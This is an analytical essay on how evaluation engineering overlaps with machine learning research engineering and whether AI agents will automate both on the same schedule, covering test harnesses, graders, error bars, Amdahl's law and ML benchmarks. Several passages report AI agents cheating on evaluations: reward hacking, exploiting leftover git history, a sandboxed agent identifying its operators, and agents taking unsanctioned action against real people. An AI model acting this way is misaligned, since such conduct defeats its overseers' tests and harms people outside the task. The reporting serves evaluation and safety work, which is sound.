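# Overlap between evaluation engineering skills and machine learning research engineering skills

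## What evaluation engineers and machine learning research engineers do

Evaluation engineers build and run tests of AI models. Machine learning research engineers write and run the code for AI research. They prepare data, train models, run experiments, speed up computation and look for bugs. The big AI developers employ both. Evaluation engineers also work at organisations that test other people's models, including METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures the capabilities and risks of AI systems; the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body; and Apollo Research, a London group that looks for models that deceive their overseers. The two jobs are similar enough that some people expect AI to take over both at the same time.

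An evaluation is a repeatable test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. It consists of tasks, a way to run them and a way to score them. A few years ago, the typical task was a question with a known answer. Many evaluations now test agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a command line. This change made evaluation a serious engineering job, because someone has to build the environment the agent works in.

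### Two meanings of "harness"

Software engineers have long used "test harness" for the code that runs a program under test and records what happens, and AI evaluators adopted the phrase. People who build coding agents later began using "harness" for the code that surrounds a model and lets it act. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines both an "evaluation harness" and an "agent harness (or scaffold)". OpenAI's job posting for its coding agent, *AI Systems Engineer, Codex Agents*, uses the word only for the code around the model. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, count seven kinds of editable part in such a harness: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware, skills, sub-agent settings and long-term memory. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) also uses "harness" for the code around the model. *The Anatomy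 of Harness Engineering*, by Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026), uses both senses.

Engineers use "harness" for two different things, so "We fixed the harness and the score went up" could mean that the test had been marking correct answers wrong or that the agent got better tools. From here on, a test harness is the software that runs a model on an evaluation's tasks, isolates each run, records it and scores it. A scaffold is the code around a model that makes it an agent (tools, memory, prompts, control loop), even where the engineers who wrote it call it a harness.

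### Building one evaluation

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model can repair a failing training run, the long computation in which a program adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit data. A run can fail by crashing, or by finishing normally but producing a bad model. This example is invented, but many of the mistakes described below really happened.

The team first chooses the ability to measure, which means deciding what people could conclude from a good score. If every broken run in the set ends with an error message that names the faulty line, the evaluation measures the ability to read error messages. Its validity, the degree to which it measures what people say it measures, is then poor, even if everything else works well. Making an evaluation valid requires someone who has debugged real training runs and knows what decision the score will inform. Anthropic has advertised for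 an engineer to work on validity, including whether its safety evaluations reflect real use and whether its graders are accurate.

The evaluation engineer then writes the tasks. Each might be a folder containing a training script, a dataset, the log of a bad training run and an instruction to bring validation accuracy to at least 90% within an hour without changing the model's architecture. Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. Two experts should independently reach the same verdict on any attempt, and each task should include a reference solution to prove that it can be solved. This work is mostly careful writing by people who know the subject, and even specialists make mistakes. METR once found tasks in its own benchmark where the instructions were to reach a certain score but the grading required agents to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions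 did worse than models that ignored them.

Some planted faults break nothing, which can inflate an agent's repair rate. In *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026), which covers 30 sets of agent runs on repairing computer networks, repair rates ranged from 18% to 77%. Leaving out the inert scenarios lowered the range to 7% to 73%, and the weakest model kept well under half of its apparent success rate. The team should also include some healthy training runs, which the agent should leave alone, and a simple baseline for comparison. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026) has both. An agent and a fixed script each repaired seven of 15 damaged object-detection models, and neither changed any of the six healthy ones. The comparison favours the script, because its author knew the families of fault in advance and the agent did not. Still, without the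 script, a reader would have credited all seven repairs to the agent's ability to diagnose faults.

The agent then needs a sandbox, a closed computing environment where it can run code without reaching anything else. Building one takes infrastructure and security work. Every attempt has to start clean, because agents can exploit what earlier attempts leave behind. Anthropic found that its model Claude gained an advantage on some tasks by examining the git history of previous attempts. In the training-run example, a leftover file of repaired model weights would give the agent a similar advantage. A memory limit that kills every long job has the opposite effect and makes all models look equally incapable. Sandboxes also don't always isolate the agent from the outside world. In work published in April 2026, UK AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, and the agent identified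 the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators. Later that year, the institute disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations.

A grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. In this evaluation, the grader can be a program that retrains the model with the repaired script and measures its accuracy on data the agent never saw. The repair is therefore a verifiable task, meaning that a program can check its success against a fixed measure. To also score the agent's explanation of the fault, the team would need a person, or a second model whose verdicts someone has compared with a person's.

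Writing graders takes ordinary programming skill and the ability to anticipate how an agent might cheat. An agent might copy the validation data into the training set, or rewrite the function that computes accuracy. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. It is common, and in July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Graders can also be too strict. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research. A researcher then found that a grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%.

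To relate a model's score to human work, the team pays skilled engineers to do the same tasks and times them. These timings let the team state the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. The work involves recruiting people, paying them in a way that rewards honest effort, and checking what they hand in, so it is closer to running a laboratory study than to programming. METR has listed separate jobs for it, including a Human Data Lead. The results are easy to bias. People who have never seen the codebase need hours to learn what its regular maintainers know, which makes the tasks take longer and the model look more capable. Excluding everyone who gave up makes the tasks look shorter than they are.

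Someone then has to build the scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to the sandbox, returns the output, trims long logs and keeps notes. This takes software engineering skill and a sense of how models behave, and the design choices affect scores a lot. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the model, Lin and colleagues report success rates of 47.2%, 62.9% and 71.9% for three human-designed scaffolds on the same 89 command-line tasks. In the training-run evaluation, a scaffold that cuts off every command after ten minutes would stop the agent from seeing a long run finish.

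Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, token budgets (how much text the model may read and write), scaffold changes or fine-tuning (extra training on a narrow set of examples). It requires the habits of an experimenter. With too little elicitation, a team reports that a model can't do something it can. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual caps on computation changed both the measured capability of agents and the apparent pace of frontier progress. Too much tuning on the same tasks overstates the model's ability, because the score then partly measures how well the team has fitted its prompts to those tasks. Teams usually guard against this with a held-out test, which is kept from whoever is optimising and used to check whether an improvement carries over. For example, a team could tune on a dozen tasks and report results only on forty others.

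After the runs, people read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the agent did. Anthropic does not take a score at face value until someone has read some of them, because only the transcript shows whether the agent made a real mistake or the grader rejected a valid answer. A good reader would notice, for example, if accuracy rose because the agent quietly deleted the hard examples. Nobody can read every transcript, though. Apollo Research's *Evaluations Engineer* (2025) describes a test campaign roughly every two weeks, with thousands of runs across hundreds of environments, and Apollo's engineers use language models to find the passages worth a closer look.

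Last comes the report, with error bars. Take 40 tasks, five attempts at each and an overall success rate of 60%. If all 200 attempts were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. They are not independent, since a task that defeats the model once will tend to defeat it again. For n tasks with k attempts each, a success rate p and a correlation ρ between attempts at the same task, the standard error is approximately

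√( p(1 − p) / (nk) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] )

With ρ at 0.5 this gives 0.06, so the margin is about 12 points, nearly double the naive figure. Adding tasks can shrink the margin much further than adding attempts per task, but it is also more expensive.

Repeated runs are still worthwhile. *FaulT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of network troubleshooting, ran three agents three times each on 200 scenarios, and the score changed by 0.5 or more between passes in 8% of agent-scenario pairs. One pass took about 59 hours and cost about $165. The choice of summary also matters, because reporting only one correct figure can make an agent look excellent or unreliable. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 98% chance of at least one success in three independent attempts, but only a 42% chance of succeeding in all three.

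### The research engineer's cycle

A research engineer's work follows a similar pattern. For example, the engineer might test whether removing near-duplicate documents from the training data makes a small language model better for the same amount of computation.

The hypothesis has to be specific enough that an experiment could disprove it. The engineer predicts that the cleaned data will lower the model's prediction error on unseen text, chooses what size of model to test, and decides how large a reduction would support the hypothesis. These choices take knowledge of earlier work and some judgment. A badly chosen experiment can use up the computing budget and still be too small to detect the effect, or find an effect that disappears in larger models.

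The engineer then writes a program that finds the duplicates, builds a data pipeline, changes the training script, and creates a configuration file for each version. Bugs that crash the program do less harm than bugs that let it run but change what the experiment tests. For example, if the cleaning step also changes the order of the documents, the experiment tests two things at once. If copies of the test documents stay in only one of the two training sets, the comparison is worthless. *MLToolBench* (2026), a collection of 67 diagnostic tools for machine learning work, gives a fair idea of what to check: missing values and label balance in the data, consistent configurations and array shapes in the code, and trends and plateaus in the results.

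A training run may occupy one processor for an hour or thousands for months. Managing the largest runs is an operations job. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* describes staff who are on call during launches and trace faults through hardware, networking, training dynamics and the evaluation infrastructure. They need to know distributed systems and how to keep expensive chips busy. Poor work at this stage wastes money, for example when a run stalls overnight or a machine dies and nobody has saved a recent copy of the model.

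Debugging starts when a result looks wrong or suspiciously good. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) notes that a failed experiment doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad, since the fault may lie in the environment, a software dependency or the surrounding test code. The engineer rules out causes by checking whether the old version still reproduces its old score, whether the model can memorise ten examples, and whether the problem disappears on a different machine. Someone who skips these checks may abandon a good idea because of a typo, which probably happens fairly often and rarely comes to light.

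To analyze the results, the engineer repeats both versions with different random seeds and compares them using the same amount of compute. The engineer also runs ablations, which are repeats with one component removed, to see what caused the change. A common error is to spend much more time tuning the new method than the old one. The engineer then decides what to try next and repeats the process.

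Evaluation happens throughout this cycle. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined 1,338 attempts by AI agents at the same sort of work, improving a model after its main training, and counted an average of 3.8 training runs and 13.8 evaluations per attempt. The ratio may differ for human engineers. But running an evaluation is much less work than making one. The engineer in the duplicates example only had to check whether a standard measure of error changed, while the team with the broken training runs had to create a measure and then find out whether it was meaningful.

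### The skills side by side

| Component skill | In evaluation engineering | In machine learning research engineering | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python and general software engineering | Test harnesses, scaffolds, analysis scripts | Data pipelines, training code, analysis scripts | Shared |
| Debugging across layers | Tracing an odd score to the model, the test harness, the data or the machines | Tracing a bad run to the idea, the code, the data or the machines | Shared |
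| Experimental design and statistics | Repeated attempts, held-out tasks, error bars | Fair baselines, ablations, repeated seeds | Shared |
| Running jobs at scale | Thousands of separate containers | Many chips working on one model | Partly shared |
| Writing tasks and graders | Central | Central when training agents, rare elsewhere | Partly shared |
| Building scaffolds, elicitation | Central | Common when training agents | Partly shared |
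| Reading transcripts | Central | Common when training agents; elsewhere, curves and logs | Partly shared |
| Containing agents securely | Central for dangerous abilities | Needed wherever agents run code during training | Partly shared |
| Training dynamics and chip performance | Only when elicitation includes fine-tuning | Central | Distinct to research engineering |
| Choosing what to measure, checking validity | Central | Usually takes over an existing measure | Distinct to evaluation |
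| Timing human baselines | Needed for time horizons | Rare | Distinct to evaluation |
| Reporting to regulators and the public | Common at outside testers | Rare | Distinct to evaluation |

The marks in the right-hand column are judgements, and they depend heavily on the kind of research engineer being compared. For one who trains agents by reinforcement learning, most of the "partly shared" rows become "shared". Reinforcement learning lets a model attempt tasks and rewards it for success, so it needs a task, a sandbox and a grader, which are also the parts of an evaluation. The overlap is mostly limited to the top three rows for an engineer who keeps a very large pretraining run going.

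### What employers ask for

Job advertisements bear this out, though they list what employers hope for and don't show how people spend their time. The clearest example is METR, which has merged its research engineer and research scientist vacancies into a single post. METR (2026) says the work of the evaluation team, for which it is mainly hiring, is much more about research execution and software engineering than about research science. The advertisement for that team, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, requires strong engineering, speed, and enough attention to detail to spot bugs in transcripts, and lists research taste as only "nice to have". A separate METR infrastructure post requires eight years of work with cloud systems, for a job managing many thousands of containers running at once.

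UK AISI's *Software Engineer* builds Inspect, the institute's open-source evaluation framework, along with its sandboxes and the systems that host models. The institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* role is on a team that studies whether evaluations stay reliable as models become harder to read. Scientists on the team propose and design experiments, and engineers build the systems that make those experiments run fast. Applicants can place themselves anywhere between the scientist and engineer roles. Apollo wants its evaluations engineers to have strong Python and an eye for anomalies in messy data, but does not require a formal background.

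Anthropic recruits for both jobs under the title "research engineer". Its advert *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations* requires strong Python and experience with large, reliable systems, and lists statistics, prompting and scaffolding as preferred. One sample project is to work out within hours whether a strange score in the middle of a training run comes from the model, the test harness, the data or the infrastructure. In an older advert for evaluation work, Anthropic did not require previous AI research experience. For its London pretraining job, by contrast, it looks for people who have trained large language models or who know the specialised software and chips in depth. This is a barrier for evaluation engineers who want to move into pretraining, and it matches the row on training dynamics.

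Some jobs fall between these and are hard to classify. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Code RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026) covers coding tasks, the programs that verify them and the training experiments that use them. The advert lists experience with test harnesses and sandboxes as an advantage. The salary is $500,000 to $850,000, against $320,000 to $485,000 for the model evaluations post. OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* combines evaluations and training environments in one job. Its holders should be able to "define the hypothesis, build the pipeline, run the model, analyze the result", which is almost word for word the research engineer's cycle.

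Employers differ in what they ask for on the use of AI tools. UK AISI requires both its scientists and its engineers to be able to "build, supervise and orchestrate AI agents" and to check the quality of the output. Apollo Research wants an "AI power-user" who also knows when not to use AI, and it already automates parts of building, running and analysing its evaluations. OpenAI asks for loops that automate the study of its models. METR's evaluation advert, the UK AISI software post and Anthropic's pretraining post do not mention AI coding tools. This is weak evidence of a real difference, since by 2026 employers may take the use of coding agents for granted.

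## The argument from shared skills to a shared schedule

If the same skills make a person good at both jobs, an agent that acquires them should become useful for both at about the same time. Some people extend this to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Dylan Bowman, who researches evaluations at Apollo, worries that one organisation's plan to automate alignment research will produce a lot of progress in capabilities research (work that makes models more able), because the two kinds of automated researcher are "such similar things to aim for". With evaluation engineering included, the argument goes like this:

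1. Evaluation engineering consists mostly of coding and experimentation.
2. AI agents improve fastest at coding and experimentation.
3. Skill carries over between such tasks, so an agent that gets better at machine learning engineering gets about as much better at evaluation engineering.
4. AI will therefore automate evaluation engineering when it automates machine learning research engineering.
5. Empirical alignment research, the kind that proceeds by experiments on models, uses the same skills, so it will follow the same schedule.

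### What has to be true

Whether evaluation engineering is "mostly" coding and experimentation depends on hours, which job advertisements don't show. Rough figures exist for researchers at AI developers. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumes that these researchers spent half their time coding before AI, which is about the median of what people found reasonable when asked. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), some participants' accounts of their work suggested that agents able to pass engineering tests might take over half their hours. Evaluation engineers could range from well above half, for someone who maintains sandboxes all week, to well below, for someone who recruits people for human baselines and argues about validity.

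There is good evidence that agents improve fastest at coding, at least where a program can check the result. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports faster progress on three of four capability measures after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. The trend for these models was roughly two to three times as steep. All three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. WeirdML is an awkward exception because its problems are in machine learning, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier data to compare against. There is less evidence about experimentation. Current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*,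 and they provide little evidence of how well AI can generate research ideas or choose among them.

Skill at one kind of task does not always carry over to another. METR (2026) reports that time horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on seeing the screen. Evaluation engineering and machine learning engineering are much more alike than software and those visual tasks, since both happen mostly in code and on the command line, so an agent's ability probably carries over between them. The argument also requires the same level of ability to be good enough for both jobs, which is a harder condition to meet.

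METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failure has serious consequences and is hard to spot. Writing graders is often such a task. Suppose an agent writes graders for 40 tasks and gets each one right 90% of the time. On average four will be wrong, and the chance that all 40 are right is about 1.5%. At 98% reliability, that chance is still only 45%. A research engineer's agent may fail just as often, but a broken training script often crashes or produces a worse score, while a broken grader produces a believable number.

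Alignment research can follow the same schedule only if its progress depends mainly on getting experiments done. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) disputes that it does, because many of the tasks involved are hard to supervise.

### From faster tasks to faster jobs

Even with all of this granted, equal skill does not give equal schedules. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and agents make a share s of the work k times faster while the rest takes as long as before. The job now takes (1 − s) + s/k, so

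speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

However large k becomes, the speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − s). Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who described it in 1967 for programs running on several processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people working with AI agents, where the part that stays slow is the work new enough to need human thought.

Here is the result for two invented jobs, one 60% coding and one 90% coding, with no help on anything else:

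| How much faster coding gets (k) | Job that is 60% coding | Job that is 90% coding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 10 times | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 times | 2.5 | 9.2 |
| No limit | 2.5 | 10 |

The agents have the same coding skill in both columns. The two jobs speed up by similar amounts when coding gets twice as fast, but this early similarity doesn't last. The job that is 90% coding doubles in speed when k reaches 2.25, while the other doubles when k reaches 6. If k doubled every year, the second job would reach that point about 17 months after the first. The first job triples in speed at a k of about 3.9, and the second never does.

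Under the formula, either job could be the slower one, and the two could coincide if their shares happen to match. An engineer who builds test harnesses could easily have a share of 90%, while a research engineer who spends much of the week choosing experiments could have a share of 60%.

The picture changes a lot when the other work speeds up too. If it goes m times faster, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − s)/m + s/k)

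With k still at 10, doubling the speed of the other work (m = 2) raises the overall speedup from 2.2 to 3.8 for the 60% job and from 5.3 to 7.1 for the 90% job. At m = 3 the speedups are 5.2 and 8.1, and at m = 10 both jobs go ten times faster. Modest help with meetings, reading and planning therefore speeds up the 60% job more than any further improvement in coding could.

The share can also grow as agents learn to do new kinds of task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this growth separately from how efficiently AI does the tasks it can already do. For the job that is 60% coding, raising k from 10 to 100 increases the speedup from 2.2 to 2.5, while keeping k at 10 and adding another tenth of the job to what agents can do increases it to 2.7.

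### When the mix of work changes

Amdahl's formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but when code takes less time to write, people write more of it. Kwa worked out how much this matters, starting from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of the original time and k is 8, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 1.8. But if every unit of research needed a fixed amount of code, code output could at most have doubled, however fast the agents were. An eightfold rise therefore means the mix changed, assuming the lines of code from the two periods are comparable.

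Kwa therefore uses production functions, which economists use to describe how inputs combine into output. In the simplest, the Cobb–Douglas function, the speedup is M^β, where M is the growth in code output and β is coding's original share of the time. With M = 8 and β = 1/2, the speedup is about 2.8. Kwa also tries versions in which code and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other, and the estimate stays between about 2.75 and 2.91. If the other work also goes 1.3 times faster, the Cobb–Douglas estimate rises to 3.22.

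Kwa acknowledges that lines of code are a poor measure of useful code. AI may use more lines to do the same thing, and researchers may be producing things they would never have bothered to write by hand. A version of the model that allows for wordier code and for smaller gains on the code that matters most gives 1.84 to 2.08, while Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5. Even if the mix of work can change, the two jobs still don't share a schedule. With coding ten times faster, the Cobb–Douglas formula gives speedups of about 4.0 for the job that is 60% coding and 7.9 for the other.

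Other work in economics gives less support for adding up tasks. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so that one bad part spoils the whole. Workers who automate some tasks spend the freed time on the rest, which can make that work more valuable. Averaging exposure to automation across tasks then overstates how much labour machines will displace. An evaluation fits this description well, since excellent code is of little use if its tasks measure the wrong ability.

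*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the order of the tasks matters as well. Suppose a ten-hour job includes six hours of coding, which an agent speeds up tenfold, and a human spends 15 minutes checking the work each time the agent hands it back. The job takes 4.85 hours if the coding comes in one block, but 6.1 hours if it comes in six blocks with human decisions in between. Evaluation engineers alternate between running agents, reading transcripts and repairing graders, but research engineers also alternate often between tasks, so it is hard to tell which job loses more time this way.

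Faster staff would probably make more difference in evaluation than in pretraining, because evaluation usually takes far less compute. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that progress in AI research and development grows with the speed of the staff to the power 0.55 and with experimental compute to the power 0.45. Staff who work four times faster on the same compute would make progress only about 2.1 times faster. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents, and thinks 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. If the labour exponent for evaluation were 0.8, a figure used here only for illustration, the same staff would get about three times as much done.

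The word "automate" is also somewhat loose. *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a discussion of the 2025 scenario forecast *AI 2027*, notes that if 1% of AI research gets no help, progress can accelerate at most a hundredfold. It also offers a stricter reading of the forecast, in which a "superhuman coder" must beat every research engineer at every purely engineering task, including the ones hardest to automate. An agent that good could almost certainly write test harnesses. On that reading, the claim of a shared schedule is close to true by definition for the coding part of evaluation, but it doesn't extend to choosing what to measure.

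### Automating a pipeline and automating research

Marius Hobbhahn's *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025) instead separates "pipeline automation", in which AI carries out a procedure that people designed, from "research automation", in which AI also comes up with the ideas and tests them. Pipelines need some adaptation to context but no major new insight. In April 2025, Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, thought AI could already automate many safety pipelines, but he was much more sceptical about automating research.

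Hobbhahn describes four stages for evaluations. Language models were already writing large sets of short questions, and the next step would be a pipeline that generates complex environments for agents. Developers would then give the pipeline more of what human evaluators know, through examples, retrieved documents and fine-tuning. After that, "eval agents" would continuously build and improve environments from a general specification, making many of the design decisions, while people did the threat modelling (working out what could go wrong and how). In the last stage, the agents would do the threat modelling too.

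Hobbhahn argues that building evaluations is much narrower than AI research and development in general, and easier to formalise. Specialised systems might therefore create and maintain millions of good evaluations "at least one generation" of AI before systems can automate AI research. Research on evaluations, including how to design them and how to elicit a model's abilities, would be automated like any other AI research. For an evaluation engineer who does both kinds of work, the two would not share a schedule, because evaluation building would be automated first.

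Hobbhahn presents the claim about narrowness as a personal impression from doing the work. The claim fits some evaluations better than others. A weaker model can write a test of a stronger model's tendencies, such as whether it lies under pressure, but testing the stronger model's abilities is harder because the task may be too difficult for the model that writes it. Hobbhahn suggests tasks whose answers a program can check even though no current system can find them. Such tasks exist, but using only them limits what an evaluation can measure.

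### The tenfold forecast

Jan Wehner's January 2026 paper *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts which research areas AI will speed up tenfold first. Wehner expects most areas of capabilities research to reach that threshold before most areas of safety research. If the mix of work stayed fixed, agents would have to accelerate more than nine-tenths of it to produce a tenfold speedup, though Wehner also counts gains from better research.

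Wehner scored five safety areas and five capabilities areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with 10 the most favourable to a speedup. Each area's total is a weighted average of its scores, which combine Wehner's own judgements with ratings from three AI models. The safety areas average 5.21 and the capabilities areas 6.45. Agent scaffolding ranks first of the ten, and evaluations of dangerous capabilities rank fifth, the highest of any safety area. Evaluation engineers also build scaffolds, so two parts of their job have quite different forecasts. The last column below shows how much each factor adds to scaffolding's lead.

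| Factor (weight) | Dangerous capability evaluations | Agent scaffolding | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks (1.0) | 7.62 | 7.50 | −0.01 |
| Engineering more than insight (1.5) | 7.56 | 7.50 | −0.01 |
| Available data (0.2) | 4.12 | 5.88 | +0.04 |
| Feedback quality (2.5) | 3.62 | 7.50 | +1.13 |
| Needs labour more than compute (2.5) | 7.62 | 6.62 | −0.29 |
| Low risk of sabotage by the AI (0.4) | 1.00 | 9.00 | +0.37 |
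| Companies' incentive (0.5) | 5.38 | 8.75 | +0.20 |
| Weighted average | 5.93 | 7.35 | +1.42 |

The two areas are practically identical in task length and amount of engineering. Nearly all of the difference between them comes from feedback quality, meaning how easily someone can tell whether the work succeeded. An engineer can see whether a change to a scaffold raised the score, but has no such number for a change to an evaluation.

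The forecast that capabilities research will speed up first also depends almost entirely on feedback quality. If you leave feedback quality out of the weighted average, dangerous capability evaluations move from fifth place to second, and the averages for safety and capabilities become nearly equal, at 5.94 and 6.02. Wehner says that the conclusions depend on uncertain weights, and that a large advance in AI could speed up every area nearly at once.

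One commenter observed that the forecast assumes capabilities research needs less taste and creativity than safety research. Another noted that all five capabilities areas belong to the current approach to building language models, although some of the largest past gains came from changing the approach, such as the invention of the transformer. Wehner accepted both points in part and agreed that the forecast would be much less relevant if a new paradigm replaced the current one.

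Another objection is that once agents can do week-long tasks, measuring an improvement in them may also take a week or require a faster proxy. Feedback would then get worse for much of capabilities research, while many safety experiments could stay short. This would directly affect evaluation engineers, whose job is to measure performance on long tasks. Another commenter proposed considering whether a research area can use large amounts of mediocre work. Wehner liked the idea and thought dangerous capability evaluations would benefit a lot.

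A newcomer to technical safety research published a rougher ranking on the forum LessWrong later in 2026. It covers ten safety fields and assumes an AI with superhuman coding and reasoning, so differences in coding skill don't affect the order. It scores each field out of five for feedback quality and for companies' economic incentive to automate it. Evaluations rank sixth, with 2 for feedback and 4 for incentive. The post says designing evaluations is the hardest part, because models are weak at new ideas, and that capability tests should be easier to validate than tests of a model's tendencies. It calls evaluations one of the "safer bets" for a career.

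The sixth-place ranking means little on its own. Evaluations have the same total as the fields in fourth and fifth place, and according to the post, someone with more trust in automatically generated evaluations could rank them differently. In the comments, its author also agreed that once AI automates one of these fields, the others will soon follow. A safer field might therefore stay safe for only a short time.

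### Shared skill or quality of feedback

The order in which models become good at these jobs could be predicted from shared skill or from feedback quality. If shared skill determines the order, each new model should improve at evaluation engineering and machine learning engineering together, and a model that leads at one should usually lead at the other. Models would become good at empirical alignment research soon after, and the remaining differences would mostly reflect how much of each job is coding.

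If feedback determines how soon agents can take over a task, they would take over some parts of both jobs sooner than others. They would soon be able to tune a scaffold against a fixed score, or make a training run cheaper at the same accuracy. They would take longer to learn to judge whether a task measures the right ability, or whether an experiment supports its hypothesis, even where the code is no harder to write. Wehner traces the emphasis on feedback partly to Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). According to Wehner, Carlsmith expects research that aims to improve a clear metric to be the easiest to automate, ordinary experimental science to be harder, and conceptual work to be the hardest.

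Feedback should matter for two reasons. An agent with a reliable score can try something, see the result and try again. Developers can also train models by reinforcement learning on any task a program can grade, so ability should grow fastest on those tasks. Epoch's findings fit this, and Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to check. But shared skill would also predict faster progress on the programming tasks in Epoch's data, so the acceleration is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

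The predictions agree for much of evaluation engineering. A test harness is ordinary software, and an engineer can check that it starts clean containers and records every run. The predictions differ most for work that is easy to code but hard to check, such as an evaluation of whether a model would deceive its users. Chan and colleagues suggest that this difficulty in checking may make safety research harder to accelerate, since a model that hides its misbehaviour can make a safety method look successful. They also say it is unclear whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams do, and recommend that companies track the difference.

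Engineers can improve the feedback on evaluation work by planting faults with known answers, or by having experts label a few hundred attempts and scoring a new grader against those labels. This gives part of the work a measurable score to raise, as Wehner recommends for safety research in general. But an agent could learn to match the experts' labels on those attempts without learning to recognise a correct answer, so someone still has to keep a held-out test and decide whether the labels are good enough.

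Economic incentive might close some of the remaining gap. Wehner scores the incentive for dangerous capability evaluations at 5.38 out of 10, while the LessWrong post scores the incentive for evaluations at 4 out of 5, partly because developers are running out of tests that their models cannot already pass. The higher score seems more accurate for the engineering. Hobbhahn points out that a pipeline for building evaluations could, with slight changes, produce training environments, so developers who pay to automate one will get much of the other. They have less reason to pay for validity, because a training environment can improve a model without measuring any particular ability well.

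## Benchmarks of machine learning engineering

Much of the evidence that agents are getting better at machine learning engineering comes from benchmarks, which are standardized evaluations whose scores can be compared. Most of these benchmarks give the agent some code or data, one or more GPUs (the chips used to train AI models), a time limit and a number to improve, and a program measures the result at the end. If machine learning engineering skills carry over to evaluation engineering, rising scores should mean that agents are getting better at evaluation engineering too. How much better depends on how much of an evaluation engineer's work the tasks include.

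### RE-Bench

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gave agents and human experts the same seven open-ended problems in machine learning research engineering. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, of which 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the benchmark's strong reference solutions.

People and agents work at different speeds, so the comparison gives both the same total time and lets them divide it into separate attempts, of which only the best counts. The human result for 32 hours is therefore the best of four eight-hour attempts, not the result of one person working on a problem for four days. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. A benchmark score twice as high doesn't mean twice as much useful research.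 The agents also date from 2024, so the human lead may not have lasted.

One of the seven problems is to build a scaffold that gets a language model to solve programming-contest problems in Rust. This is elicitation, so METR included some overlap between the two jobs when it chose to count scaffold building as research engineering. An average over all seven problems doesn't show whether agents were better or worse at this one than at the rest. Contest problems also come with test cases, so whoever builds the scaffold can test it by counting how many problems the model solves.

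### Competitions and reproductions

*MLE-bench* (2024) tests agents on 75 past machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Human competitors trained a model on a published dataset and submitted predictions, and they earned medals based on their leaderboard rank. A program scores the agent's predictions in each competition, and the original leaderboard shows whether a person with that score would have won a medal. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which agents with advanced scaffolds reached medal level in up to 47% of the competitions.

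The comparison with people is looser in *MLE-bench* than in RE-Bench because the original competitors used the tools of their day, while an agent can use newer ones. Kaggle winners also often publish their solutions, so a model's training data may include them (a problem called contamination). *MLE-bench* checks for rule-breaking and plagiarism, but a plagiarism check can only catch copied code, not ideas learned from published solutions.

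CORE-Bench gives an agent the code behind a published paper. The agent has to get the code running and report the results, which a grader compares with known values. Claude Opus 4.5's corrected score is 95%, so the benchmark is close to saturated and has little room left to distinguish good models from better ones. The score is also hard to use as evidence about evaluation engineers. More than half of it came from people repairing the evaluation and loosening the scaffold, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether an agent could have made those repairs.

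### PostTrainBench

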